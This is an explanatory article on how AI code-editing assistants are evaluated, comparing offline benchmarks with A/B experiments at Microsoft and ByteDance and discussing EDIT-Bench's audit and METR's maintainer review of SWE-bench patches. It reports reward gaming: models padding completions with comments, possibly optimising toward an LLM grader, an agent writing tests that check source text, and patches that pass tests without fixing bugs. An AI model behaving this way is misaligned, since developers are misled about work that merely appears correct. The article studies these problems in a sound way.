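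Pseudo-Online Evaluation comes closest to imitating an A/B experiment. An LLM judge predicts whether a developer would accept or reject the new model's suggestion, given what happened to an earlier suggestion in the same recorded context. The contexts are divided equally into three sets: accepted suggestions, rejected suggestions and no edit. One summary score is the predicted acceptance rate divided by the predicted rejection rate. For a typical group of Phase 1 candidates, these rates were about 34% and 23%, a ratio of roughly 1.5.

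A second ratio compares how often the new model makes no suggestion where developers rejected the old suggestion with how often it makes none where they accepted it. The final 2-in-1 model had a ratio of 2.23, so it withheld suggestions more than twice as often in the rejected set as in the accepted set.

The last benchmark, Qualitative Must-Haves, has 19 cases, which Microsoft's engineers chose from failures they noticed while using the assistant themselves. An LLM judge passes or fails each answer after comparing it with examples of good and bad answers. The set can quickly show that a known fault has returned, but it is far too small to measure general quality.

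### Online metrics and the selection of candidates

In the A/B experiments, Microsoft averaged most measures over users. These are the main ones:

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
| Shown, accepted, dismissed | Suggestions per user that the editor displayed, the developer accepted, or the developer explicitly dismissed |
| Ignored | Suggestions per user that the developer neither accepted nor dismissed |
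| Accepted and retained characters (ARC) | Characters per user that the developer accepted and had not reverted after 30 seconds or 5 minutes |
| Recurring engagement | Share of users who accepted a suggestion on at least two different days |
| Time to display | Average delay between the trigger for a suggestion and its appearance |

ARC addresses a weakness of acceptance rate. Copilot's developers first tried to maximise acceptance rate, but GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Splitting one suggestion into two doesn't raise ARC, and code that the user deletes at once doesn't count towards it.

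ARC has the opposite bias, since it rewards length. The missing value in the TiDB example would add about three characters, even if the developer would have needed a long time to find the place, while a block of routine code could add hundreds. Microsoft caps each person's ARC at 35,000 characters per experiment so that a few users don't dominate the average. Length can also distort training, as GitHub found when an early version of its completion model learned to write longer completions padded with comments.

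Microsoft chose candidates in stages, starting with the test that needed the fewest resources. Late in Phase 1 and throughout Phase 2, the engineers ran the 19 Must-Haves on a copy of the model from every hundredth training step, and looked more closely at the steps around the best copies. Promising copies went through the other four benchmarks. The best of those went to the company's own developers and to human raters, and a few reached an A/B experiment.

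Each experiment lasted between 5 and 14 days and compared one candidate with the system then in use. Phase 1's 173 reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns from graded attempts, produced 14 candidates for A/B experiments. Phase 2's 35 runs produced 10. Microsoft stopped four of the Phase 1 experiments early, mostly because of clear declines, which left 20 candidates with complete results.

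### Correlations over 20 candidates

For these 20 candidates, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* compares offline scores with the change each candidate caused online. The main statistic is Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of candidates and $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s rank on the offline score and its rank on the online measure. (The formula assumes no ties.) A value of 1 means that both measures put the candidates in the same order, and −1 means that the orders are reversed.

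| Offline score | Online change | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation Tests, total | Shown | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Simulation Tests, total | Accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests, total | Dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Augmented HumanEval, multi-line | ARC at 30 seconds | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Output View Kind, no-edit responses | ARC at 30 seconds | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Pseudo-Online, acceptance-to-rejection ratio | Dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |
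| Pseudo-Online, acceptance-to-rejection ratio | ARC at 30 seconds | 0.06 | −0.55 |
| Qualitative Must-Haves, passes | ARC at 30 seconds | – | 0.13 |

Models with higher totals on the Simulation Tests showed developers more suggestions, and developers dismissed more of them but accepted barely more. This would make sense if the total partly measures how often a model makes suggestions, and a team that chose models by this score alone might end up with the most intrusive one.

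The Pseudo-Online ratio did better, as candidates with a higher ratio tended to have fewer dismissals in both phases. But in Phase 2 they also tended to have lower ARC, perhaps because they avoided rejections partly by offering less code. The judge may be better at identifying unwanted suggestions than at estimating how much code a developer will keep.

These findings are tentative. Each phase has only 8 to 10 experiments per comparison, and with ten, a single rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 in size to be significant at the 5% level. Microsoft tested many pairs of measures, and none of the correlations in the table was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The 95% interval for the correlation between the Pseudo-Online ratio and dismissals runs from −0.95 to −0.09 in Phase 1 and from −0.92 to +0.34 in Phase 2.

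The weak correlations don't prove that the benchmarks are useless. Most candidates that did badly offline never reached users, so the correlations only describe how well the benchmarks rank the released candidates, whose scores are close together. The online results are also noisy, with margins of error often as large as the differences between candidates, and the client settings changed between experiments. To measure how well the benchmarks predict live results, Microsoft would have to release some candidates it had rejected after offline tests, which would mean giving some users an assistant it expected to be worse.

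Another problem with the Pseudo-Online scores is that Microsoft used the same recorded contexts to tune the LLM grader that rewarded the models during training. A model could therefore improve its score by learning to produce what that grader rewarded. The online measures don't have this weakness, because they record what developers did.

### Better completion offline, less retained code online

The final 3-in-1 model shows how an offline improvement can coincide with a live decline. In the offline comparison, it did better than the 2-in-1 model on almost everything:

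| Offline measure | 2-in-1 | 3-in-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented HumanEval, single line | 92.0% | 93.7% |
| Augmented HumanEval, multi-line | 75.9% | 82.3% |
| Augmented HumanEval, random span | 84.2% | 88.0% |
| Simulation Tests (newer version), total out of 79 | 45.6 | 48.5 |
| Simulation Tests (newer version), unwanted suggestions avoided | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Qualitative Must-Haves passed, out of 19 | 19 | 18 |
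| Contexts in which the model suggests nothing | 55.5% | 47.1% |

Microsoft then ran two A/B experiments, one with the new model alone and one with the new model and four changes to the client. These are the changes relative to the system then in use, with 95% margins of error:

| Online measure | New model only | New model and client |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions | +2.92% ± 7.50 | +4.43% ± 7.41 |
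| Dismissed suggestions | +12.24% ± 12.20 | −10.06% ± 9.85 |
| ARC at 30 seconds | −13.27% ± 7.45 | −3.25% ± 5.67 |
| ARC at 5 minutes | −11.56% ± 7.83 | −2.42% ± 6.00 |
| Time to display | −10.82% ± 1.59 | −11.00% ± 1.12 |

With the model alone, developers kept considerably less suggested code and dismissed more suggestions, even though multi-line accuracy had risen by more than six points. The evidence is stronger for the drop in kept code, measured by ARC. A Bonferroni correction for the 12 reported metrics lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. Both ARC declines meet that threshold, but the rise in dismissals in the first experiment (p = 0.049) and the fall in dismissals in the second (p = 0.045) do not.

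The offline and online comparisons had different baselines. Offline, Microsoft compared the 3-in-1 model with the 2-in-1 model alone. Online, the control group had the 2-in-1 model together with the separate completion model, a stronger combination. The results therefore don't show that the offline tests picked the worse of two models.

An earlier experiment suggests how much stronger the two models were together than the 2-in-1 model alone. When Microsoft removed the completion model and used only the 2-in-1 model, accepted suggestions fell by 22.45% and ARC at 30 seconds by 18.99%. If the two experiments are comparable, the 3-in-1 model retained about 7% more characters than the 2-in-1 model alone (0.867 / 0.810 ≈ 1.07). The margins of error are wide enough to include no difference, and the experiments ran at different times. Still, the offline tests may have been right that the 3-in-1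 model was better than the 2-in-1 model alone, even though users lost something in the switch because they had been using the 2-in-1 model together with the completion model.

The same mismatch makes the ghost text figures look contradictory. Offline, ghost text rose from 47% to 73% of the model's suggestions, but users of the final system saw 12% less ghost text than the control group because the old completion model had produced only ghost text.

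Microsoft had also tried to raise ARC through training. It suspected that developers accepted incomplete suggestions and then rewrote them, so it added examples of longer completions and a grader that penalised unfinished ones. Although the average amount of inserted code per edit rose from 38 to 59 characters in the offline test, five of the ten Phase 2 candidates still had significantly lower ARC at five minutes than the system in use.

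### Changing the client while keeping the model

One of the four client changes dealt with repeated suggestions. In the old client, ghost text from the completion model disappeared when the developer moved the cursor, while next edit suggestions stayed available. With the 3-in-1 model, all suggestions initially stayed available, so a developer could ignore ghost text, move the cursor and then see the same proposal again as a next edit suggestion.

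Microsoft tested a fix that suppressed the repeats, in an A/B experiment with the same model in both groups. The fix reduced dismissed suggestions by 22.40% (± 8.87) and ignored suggestions by 5.77%. Accepted suggestions and ARC didn't change significantly, and suggestions took about 4% longer to appear.

The group with the fix was also the treatment group in the experiment on the new model and client, over the same period, so the two results can be combined. Dismissals with the fix were 0.90 times those of the old system and 0.78 times those of the new system without the fix. Without the fix, the new system would have had about 16% more dismissals than the old one (0.899 / 0.776 ≈ 1.16), although the margin of error is again wide. On this estimate, the reported 10% reduction is due to the client and is little evidence in favour of the model's edits.

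The reduction is also small in practice. In the control group, developers dismissed 2.4% of ghost text suggestions and 6.9% of other suggestions, so a 10% reduction prevents less than one dismissal per hundred suggestions displayed. Developers can also read a suggestion and ignore it, which takes time but is not counted as a dismissal.

Other experiments again kept the model fixed but changed how quickly or gradually suggestions appeared. When the client waited for a complete response instead of revealing ghost text as it arrived, developers accepted 10.22% fewer suggestions. The client also supplies draft text to speed up the model's response. When a test used a draft suited to the older model, suggestions took 11.44% longer to appear and developers accepted 7.87% fewer of them.

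Faster suggestions didn't always help. The client waits 200 milliseconds before showing stored suggestions so that they don't interrupt typing. Removing the delay made suggestions appear 8.90% sooner on average but didn't significantly increase acceptance or ARC, and Microsoft kept the delay.

An offline test that scores only the model's output would give the same result with or without the fix for repeated suggestions. It can't measure how often an ignored suggestion returns, how long the developer waits or how the edit looks on the screen. Testers could detect repeats and delays by running the whole editor automatically, as JetBrains does for completion, but they would still need tests with developers to find out how much either one matters.

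### Testing when to stay silent

The other faults that appear in live use often come from suggesting too much. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes how VS Code's developers tried to measure this before training the model that finds distant edits. They collected common series of edits, such as renaming a function and then updating its uses, and built test items with the recent edits, the cursor position and the correct next line. Some items required a jump to another line, while others required staying put, for instance when the developer was halfway through typing a name. They measured accuracy on the two kinds separately.

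When Microsoft's own developers used the first model, it nevertheless suggested so many jumps that even those in roughly the right direction became distracting. Duvvur and colleagues traced the problem to the training data, which contained far fewer examples of staying than of jumping. After they added more examples of staying, accuracy improved on both kinds of test item.

An A/B experiment then compared the system with one that suggested only nearby edits. Developers using the system wrote 23% more code through next edit suggestions, but they rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. The team then trained the system further, rewarding predicted jumps that landed close to where the developer's cursor actually went and penalising unnecessary jumps. This again increased the code written through suggestions and also lowered rejections. The reward still depends on where the developer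 was observed to go, so a jump to a different but equally sensible place receives a smaller reward.

ByteDance's test set, which Xu and colleagues used for *Diff Diffusion*, covers more ways to be unhelpful. Besides the cases that call for an edit and those that call for none, it has cases for edits across several lines, for wrongly undoing what the user has just done, and for deleting valid code. Here are the results for the model previously in use, for Mercury-Coder, a commercial model from Inception Labs, and for two versions of the new model that differ in their final training:

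| Test | Items | Previous model | Mercury-Coder | New model, version A (DPO) | New model, version B (AGRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the right edit | 122 | 45.90% | 31.97% | 49.18% | 50.00% |
| Leaves code alone when no edit is due | 278 | 91.73% | 54.32% | 92.45% | 96.40% |
| Makes the right edit across several lines | 19 | 68.42% | 36.84% | 68.42% | 73.68% |
| Wrongly undoes the user's last change | 200 | 9.0% | 52.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
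| Wrongly deletes valid code | 200 | 1.0% | 19.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Like Claude 4 in Ant Group's test, Mercury-Coder edited too often, changing code in almost half of the cases where it should have changed nothing.

The smaller differences deserve less weight. The gap between 68.42% and 73.68% is one item, since 13 of 19 were correct in one case and 14 of 19 in the other. Version B made five more correct edits than the previous model in the first group and 13 fewer unwanted edits in the second. It was also slightly more likely than version A to undo the user's work, so the choice between A and B depends on how annoying each fault is and how often each situation arises.

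In ByteDance's A/B experiment, the acceptance rate and the number of characters contributed per user input (1.05 compared with 1.06) barely changed. Accepted lines per user rose by 9.6%, while the model's median response time fell from 116 to 70.8 milliseconds. The faster response may explain the extra lines better than the higher accuracy does, but Xu and colleagues tested both changes together and report no margins of error.

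GitHub's releases in 2025 suggest that a model can show fewer suggestions without greatly reducing the number developers accept. GitHub reports that its May model displayed suggestions 18.8% less often than its predecessor, with a 23.2% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, developers accepted about the same number as before (0.812 × 1.232 ≈ 1.00). The November model displayed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, which by the same calculation means about 4% fewer accepted suggestions. Between the two releases, GitHub tested nearly thirty candidates, none of them good enough to replace the May model.

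### Faults that the A/B experiments missed

Live experiments also miss some problems. In the second round of Phase 1, two candidate models met Microsoft's criteria on the offline benchmarks and in the A/B experiment. Developers inside the company then found that the models made suggestions too often, duplicated code and put new lines in the wrong place. For example, after a user added a `password` field below `email` in one part of a program, the model would write the correct `password` line for another part but place it above `email` or one field too low.

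*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* doesn't explain why the online metrics missed this. The error may have been too rare to affect averages over all suggestions. Some developers may also have accepted the line and then moved it, which still counts as an acceptance. Microsoft added the Qualitative Must-Haves to catch such faults, along with new training data and a special grader. It then selected models by their results on those 19 cases, so a score of 18 or 19 is no longer independent evidence that a model is good.

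The two kinds of evidence revealed different problems. Most of the candidates Microsoft rejected in Phase 1 had faults that people noticed in use, such as misplaced or duplicated code, while most of those it rejected in Phase 2 had significant declines in accepted suggestions or ARC.

An A/B experiment can also be too imprecise to rule out harm. The final 2-in-1 model showed no statistically significant increase in dismissals, but the estimate was +16.00% with a margin of 19.10 points, compatible with anything from a 3% decrease to a 35% increase. Selection also biases the reported benefits upward, because Microsoft chose which models to release using the same experiments from which it reports their effects. A candidate that was lucky in its experiment is more likely to be chosen, so a repeat would probably show a smaller benefit.

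The metrics also don't measure satisfaction directly. VS Code's *Building the new GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions Model* (September 2026) announced "measurable improvements in user satisfaction" with the 3-in-1 model. The November report is more cautious. Microsoft sent a survey to about 200 of the most active users in an internal experiment, all of whom had the new model and knew they were in a test. Of the 25 who replied, three thought the suggestions had improved and 22 noticed no difference. Six mentioned problems with the editor, such as suggestions that intercepted the Tab or Enter key.

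ARC's longest window, five minutes, is short compared with the life of most code. If a developer finds a bug in an accepted suggestion the next day, that suggestion has already counted toward the score. VS Code's *MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) also checks whether code generated in Copilot's chat survives until the commit. This is a better test of lasting use, though committed code can still be wrong.

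Averages over users also hide disagreement. If one version of an assistant pleases half its users and irritates the other half, an A/B experiment may report no change. *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) reports that some developers asked for fewer suggestions and others for more, and that no single default could satisfy both. Copilot now has low, medium and high eagerness settings. In a demonstration that starts from the first line of a new class, the low setting offers five small suggestions and leaves the developer to decide which functions to add. The high setting offers three larger ones that anticipate later work, such as handling errors.

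## EDIT-Bench: test problems taken from real editing requests

Few researchers can run experiments on Microsoft's scale. It costs less to record the requests developers make in their own work and turn them into problems that anyone can rerun on a new model. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for edits that developers request in words. The requests are real, but the few that became test problems are not typical, and some of the tests reject correct answers.

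### Requests from Copilot Arena

EDIT-Bench grew out of Copilot Arena, a free VS Code extension that compares language models during ordinary programming. It shows developers completions from two models, and they accept one or keep typing. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranks ten models using 11,604 such choices, collected from 1,642 users over three months. The ranking barely correlated with those from three benchmarks of stored problems (correlations from −0.15 to 0.10), although with so few models even a moderate correlation would be hard to detect.

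The extension also offers edits. The developer highlights some code, types a request and chooses between two proposed changes. The median request is 34 characters long, according to Arena, which publishes the project's leaderboard. One request in EDIT-Bench is just "remove". The developer had highlighted nothing, and the file contained faulty functions called `remove_vertex` and `remove_edge`, so Chi and colleagues concluded that the developer wanted those functions fixed.

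Invented requests are usually clearer than real ones. Cassano, Li and colleagues wrote the problems for their CanItEdit benchmark by hand (*Can It Edit?*, 2023). The benchmark now has 105 problems, each with a "lazy" and a "descriptive" instruction. In the easiest problem, the lazy instruction is "Make the name fully uppercase." The descriptive instruction names the function and gives two examples of correct output.

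### From 2,672 accepted edits to 108 problems

Chi and colleagues started with 2,672 requests from 458 users. They kept those in Python and JavaScript (just over 1,700) and removed near-duplicates, trivial requests such as adding one parameter, and stylistic ones such as adding a comment. That left about 470, and they managed to build working tests for 109.

This selection makes the problems easier because the 2,672 requests include only those for which the developer accepted an edit. It excludes requests for which developers rejected both proposals, as they did in 14.6% of their votes. The selection also makes the problems harder because Chi and colleagues removed trivial requests, which are part of everyday work and which models probably handle well. A model's score therefore doesn't estimate the share of real requests it would satisfy.

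Five experienced programmers wrote the test harnesses, which contain the test cases and everything needed to run them, such as software packages and stand-in files. The programmers saw the request, the file, the highlighted code, the cursor position and sample answers from two models. Chi and colleagues asked them to write tests that accept any implementation that met the developer's intent, and to drop problems that were still ambiguous. A second programmer then reviewed each harness.

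Chi and colleagues first tried having a coding agent write the tests. Its tests often checked for particular text in the source code, even when the agent was told not to do this. Every model scored 0% on the tests from a fully automatic version of the process. They kept the agent only for setting up the software environment.

Finally, EDIT-Bench uses GPT-4o translations to provide each of its 108 core problems in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Polish, for a total of 540. (The core count varies slightly between versions.) The translations test whether a model can handle other human languages, but they add no new programming tasks. A score of 65% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points if the 540 problems were independent, but about nine with 108 problems.

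### Forty models, with and without the highlight

Each model received the file and the request and had one attempt to write out the whole edited file. Of 40 models, only Claude Sonnet 4 passed more than 60% of the 540 problems, scoring 64.8%. The number of models above 60% depends on the choice of problems, since five exceed it on the 108 core problems in the leaderboard that Chi and colleagues maintain. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants.

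On average, the models did best at fixing bugs (52.2%) and worst at adding features (39.6%). Instructions for the harder half of the problems were just over a fifth as long as usual, which suggests that much of the difficulty was working out what the developer wanted.

Chi and colleagues also varied what seven of the models could see:

| Model | File and request | With highlight | With highlight and cursor position |
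|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.4% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 51.5% | 54.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 53.0% | 56.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 53.0% | 56.5% | 44.8% |
| o3-mini | 60.0% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 54.6% | 56.5% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 56.5% | 53.9% | 53.9% |

Adding the highlighted code raised the average score by only 0.7 points, with five models improving and two getting worse, although EDIT-Bench calls this information crucial. Adding the cursor position helped two models, hurt four and left one unchanged. The paper's claim that context changes performance by "up to 11%" is based on one model, GLM-4.6, whose score fell when it received the cursor position.

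The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the highlight either. Every prompt that included highlighted code also included an instruction to change nothing else. A model that followed this instruction might leave out a change needed elsewhere in the file, such as a new import.

*SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) tested two agent systems on most of the EDIT-Bench problems and found equally little benefit from the extra information. In all five languages, both systems did at least as well when given only the file and the request.

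### Which kinds of work are missing

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026), in *Edit, But Verify*, searched more than 150 code benchmarks for ones that combine human-written editing instructions with tests. They found only two, EDIT-Bench and CanItEdit, and audited all 213 problems. They justify the audit partly by saying that instructed edits make up about 19% of interactions with coding assistants. That figure comes from Cassano and colleagues, who counted 831 edits among 4,188 chatbot conversations containing code, so it doesn't describe requests made in an editor.

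Over 90% of the problems are in Python, and none is in TypeScript, the most used language on GitHub. The requests that Chi and colleagues recorded were more varied, with 43% in Python, 21% in JavaScript or TypeScript and 18% in PHP. They excluded PHP when they limited the set to Python and JavaScript. They then lost most of the JavaScript candidates because testing was difficult, producing working tests for only 9 of 100, compared with 104 of 370 in Python.

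The mix of software in these benchmarks is also unrepresentative. Work on AI and machine learning makes up 36.1% of EDIT-Bench but 7% of activity in Copilot Arena. Algorithm problems make up 68.6% of CanItEdit but 18% of Copilot Arena activity. Code for user interfaces and servers makes up 46% of Copilot Arena activity, but 24.1% of EDIT-Bench and none of CanItEdit.

Neither benchmark includes documentation, build or maintenance work, which accounts for 31.4% of the pull requests that people write. Pull requests are an imperfect standard here, since few developers would highlight code to ask for an updated dependency. Still, Arena lists documentation, testing and styling among what users of the edit feature asked for, and Chi and colleagues deliberately removed stylistic requests.

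### Tests that accept too much or too little

EDIT-Bench has a median of 4 tests per problem, and 14 of its problems have only one test. The median for CanItEdit is 13. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur also measured coverage, the share of lines that run during the tests. In the median EDIT-Bench problem, the tests run 40% of the file's lines and 85.7% of the edited lines. CanItEdit's tests run nearly every line, and Cassano and colleagues required each problem's tests to fail on the original code and pass on the corrected version.

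Tests with low coverage can still be adequate. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur could measure coverage for 91 EDIT-Bench problems, and in 39 of these the tests ran less than 75% of the edited lines. They judged that 35 of the 39 had low coverage by design, for reasons such as checking the program's output or inspecting its text, and that only four had inadequate tests.

The larger concern is that tests can miss damage to the rest of the file. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur used a language model to judge the 39 low-coverage test suites, and estimate that 59% of them, or about 23, would miss changes outside the requested region. One problem asks for Dropout layers in a neural network, and its tests count the layers. A model could add the layers correctly, alter unrelated settings in the network and still pass. Missing such changes may also explain why the highlight made so little difference, since one of its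 uses is to show the assistant what to leave alone.

Nobody has counted how many passing answers contain such damage. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) offer a way to measure it in *When Models Edit Too Much*. They added small faults to 400 correct programs, so they knew the smallest repair for each, and found that keeping an edit small is a separate skill from making it correct.

Other faults make the scores too low. All 40 models failed the same 15 core problems, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur attribute 11 of those failures to the benchmark. Their appendix describes the four real model failures but only eight of the 11 benchmark faults, though those eight are convincing. One test requires that 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² equal 5, when the sum is 7. Another problem needs a file that the harness never copies into place. A third has a test that rejects Python's recommended way of recording an error because the code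 lacks a particular string. The same fault led Chi and colleagues to give up on tests written by an agent.

Tarshish and colleagues provide some independent support. They left out 40 of 485 tasks, equivalent to eight problems in five languages, because of malformed tests, missing software or results that changed between runs.

Claude Sonnet 4 solved 72 of the 108 core problems, or 67%. Excluding the 11 disputed problems would raise its score to 74% (72 of 97), and excluding only the eight documented ones would raise it to 72%. Either correction raises every model's score by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same. Weak tests can change the ranking, though, because they favour models that make careless changes. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur cite an earlier study in which adding tests to HumanEval lowered pass rates by up to 29% and reversed some rankings.

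Chi and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. They had already acknowledged in their paper that EDIT-Bench contains little JavaScript and may not represent all real use.

### The audit's six requirements

Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur propose six requirements for future benchmarks. Their evidence supports some much better than others:

| Requirement | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Include programming languages in proportion to their use | Moderate. The gap is clear, but its effect on model rankings may be small |
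| 2. Match the kinds of software that developers edit | Good. The gap is large, and rankings differ between kinds of software |
| 3. Include maintenance, documentation and testing | Moderate. The work is common, but its share of requests in an editor is unknown |
| 4. Check that existing behaviour survives the edit | Strong. Some tests clearly miss damage, and CanItEdit shows that thorough tests are feasible |
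| 5. Keep problems independent and publish data on their quality | Strong. Problems share code, and some are impossible to pass |
| 6. Include new kinds of development, such as building AI agents | Weak. The evidence shows that such work is growing, but not that leaving it out distorts scores |

The Copilot Arena study helps separate the effect of the kind of software from that of the programming language. Chi and colleagues found that one model's win rate against another changed substantially in 28 of 90 comparisons between interface or server code and algorithms, but in only 6 of 90 between Python and other languages. Those results concern completions, and small groups of votes vary by chance, but they suggest that a benchmark with a limited budget should add more kinds of software before more languages. A TypeScript team would still need TypeScript problems to learn how often a model succeeds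 on the team's code.

The second and sixth requirements can also conflict. EDIT-Bench already has about five times as much AI work as Copilot Arena, and meeting the sixth requirement would add more unless the new problems replaced other AI problems.

The fifth addresses a real statistical problem. In EDIT-Bench, 31 of the 108 problems share code with at least one other, and 11 come from the same program for loading images. The benchmark has only 86 distinct pieces of code, so the margin of error is probably even wider than nine points. But developers do make many requests about the same file. A benchmark could preserve some of the realism that strict independence removes by keeping related requests and counting them as one group when calculating the margin.

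### One request, answered once

The six requirements don't cover what happens after the assistant's first answer. If a model misunderstands "remove", the developer only has to read one wrong edit before explaining and asking again, but EDIT-Bench counts the misunderstanding as a complete failure. It also gives full credit to a passing answer that the developer would need several minutes to check or tidy up.

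The system that Tarshish and colleagues built passed 51.2% of the problems on its first attempt and 68.6% after up to three rounds of revision. The feedback for those revisions came from the same tests that determined the score, so the gain is probably larger than a developer's comments would produce. The 68.6% is therefore also a poor comparison with Claude Sonnet 4's 64.8%, which came from a single attempt without feedback.

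Developers also edit AI-written code after accepting it. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) draws on 53,600 such edits. In its prediction task, a language model is given the inserted code with its surroundings and has to predict the developer's final version, including whether the developer deletes the code entirely. EDIT-Bench has no equivalent task, because its tests run on the model's answer before any developer has worked with it.

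## SWE-bench: patches that pass the tests but would not be merged

EDIT-Bench tests one requested edit at a time, but a coding agent may change a whole project in response to one request. SWE-bench has been the best-known benchmark for this kind of work. It runs tests on the agent's finished change. METR asked software maintainers to review changes that had passed those tests, and the maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half.

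### How an old bug report becomes a task

On GitHub, people report bugs and request features by opening an issue. A developer who resolves the issue submits a pull request, often with new tests to show that the fix works. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and turned 2,294 of them into tasks. They considered only merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, then checked each one in three steps:

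1. Restore the project as it stood before the pull request, add only the new tests, and run them.
2. Add the rest of the pull request and run the tests again.
3. Keep the task if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second.

The agent receives the issue and the old code, but not the tests. Its patch must make the failing tests pass (the "fail-to-pass" tests) without breaking tests that already passed (the "pass-to-pass" tests). The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, which check that existing features still work. If any test of either kind fails, the agent fails the task.

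In one task, a function in the mathematics library SymPy crashes when given `(2*x)/(x-1)`, and the test checks that the patched function returns the right expression. An agent can fix this in any file and with any variable names, so the test avoids the main fault of exact match. But whoever wrote the tests wanted to check one known fix, so the tests may require details that only that fix has, or miss mistakes that its author didn't make. About 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test.

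The first concern was that the tests were too strict. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, in which a test requires the exact wording of a warning. Scikit-learn's developers had settled that wording in the pull request, which the agent can't see. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks, with three people labelling each one. It discarded the 68.3% of tasks in which any of the three found a serious problem, then chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original.

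### Four maintainers and 296 pull requests

In March 2026, METR compared the automatic grades on SWE-bench Verified with maintainers' decisions. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

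The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches on GitHub as if they were ordinary pull requests, without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. Of the 296, 265 had passed the automatic tests. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejected, and used the reviews of the other 31 patches to check that assumption.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which had once been merged. They accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge an agent's patches for 34% of tasks, for example, its corrected rate is

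$$\frac{0.34}{0.68} = 0.50$$

On average, the merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score, or 24.2 points after correction. These gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an average merge rate of about 23%, or 33% after correction. Maintainers would therefore have rejected about 60% of the passing patches, or about 40% after allowing for noise. METR's "roughly half" lies between these two estimates.

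The correction assumes that reviewers reject good patches equally often whoever wrote them, and never accept bad ones. If they accept some bad ones, the corrected rate is too high. The 68% figure comes from only 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. Over that range, the corrected gap would vary from about 16 to 30 points, so there is still a gap, but its size is uncertain.

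Maintainers' fussiness over details doesn't seem to explain the gap. METR also asked how far along each patch was towards being something the maintainer would merge. About 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted any passing patch above that level as a success, the corrected results were very similar.

The maintainers chose one main reason for each rejection: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the issue. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'.

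Some of these reasons matter much more to a developer than others. A maintainer can ask for a clearer variable name and merge the patch an hour later, but a patch that only appears to fix a bug may cause trouble for months. Human contributors also usually revise their work after a review, whereas the agents had only one attempt. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write code that maintainers would merge, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

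Some conditions favoured the agents. METR deleted the agents' leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. Other conditions may have made the review less reliable. The issues were old, the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches.

The study can't show how large the gap is for current models. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it isn't evidence of a trend in either direction.

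### Wrong patches that pass

Some of the patches that maintainers rejected didn't fix the issue, a failure the tests should have caught. In the charting library seaborn, for example, a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values had to handle missing data. The original test had missing values in both x and y. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the test but fails whenever only x has a missing value.

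Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, looked for inadequate tests by having GPT-4o write extra ones. They ran the extra tests on the human fix and on agents' patches, and two researchers examined the cases where the results differed. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests, and 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tests were wrong. The benchmark's software also misread some test results, such as those spread over two lines. Correcting both problems exposed 169 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified and 176 in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark.

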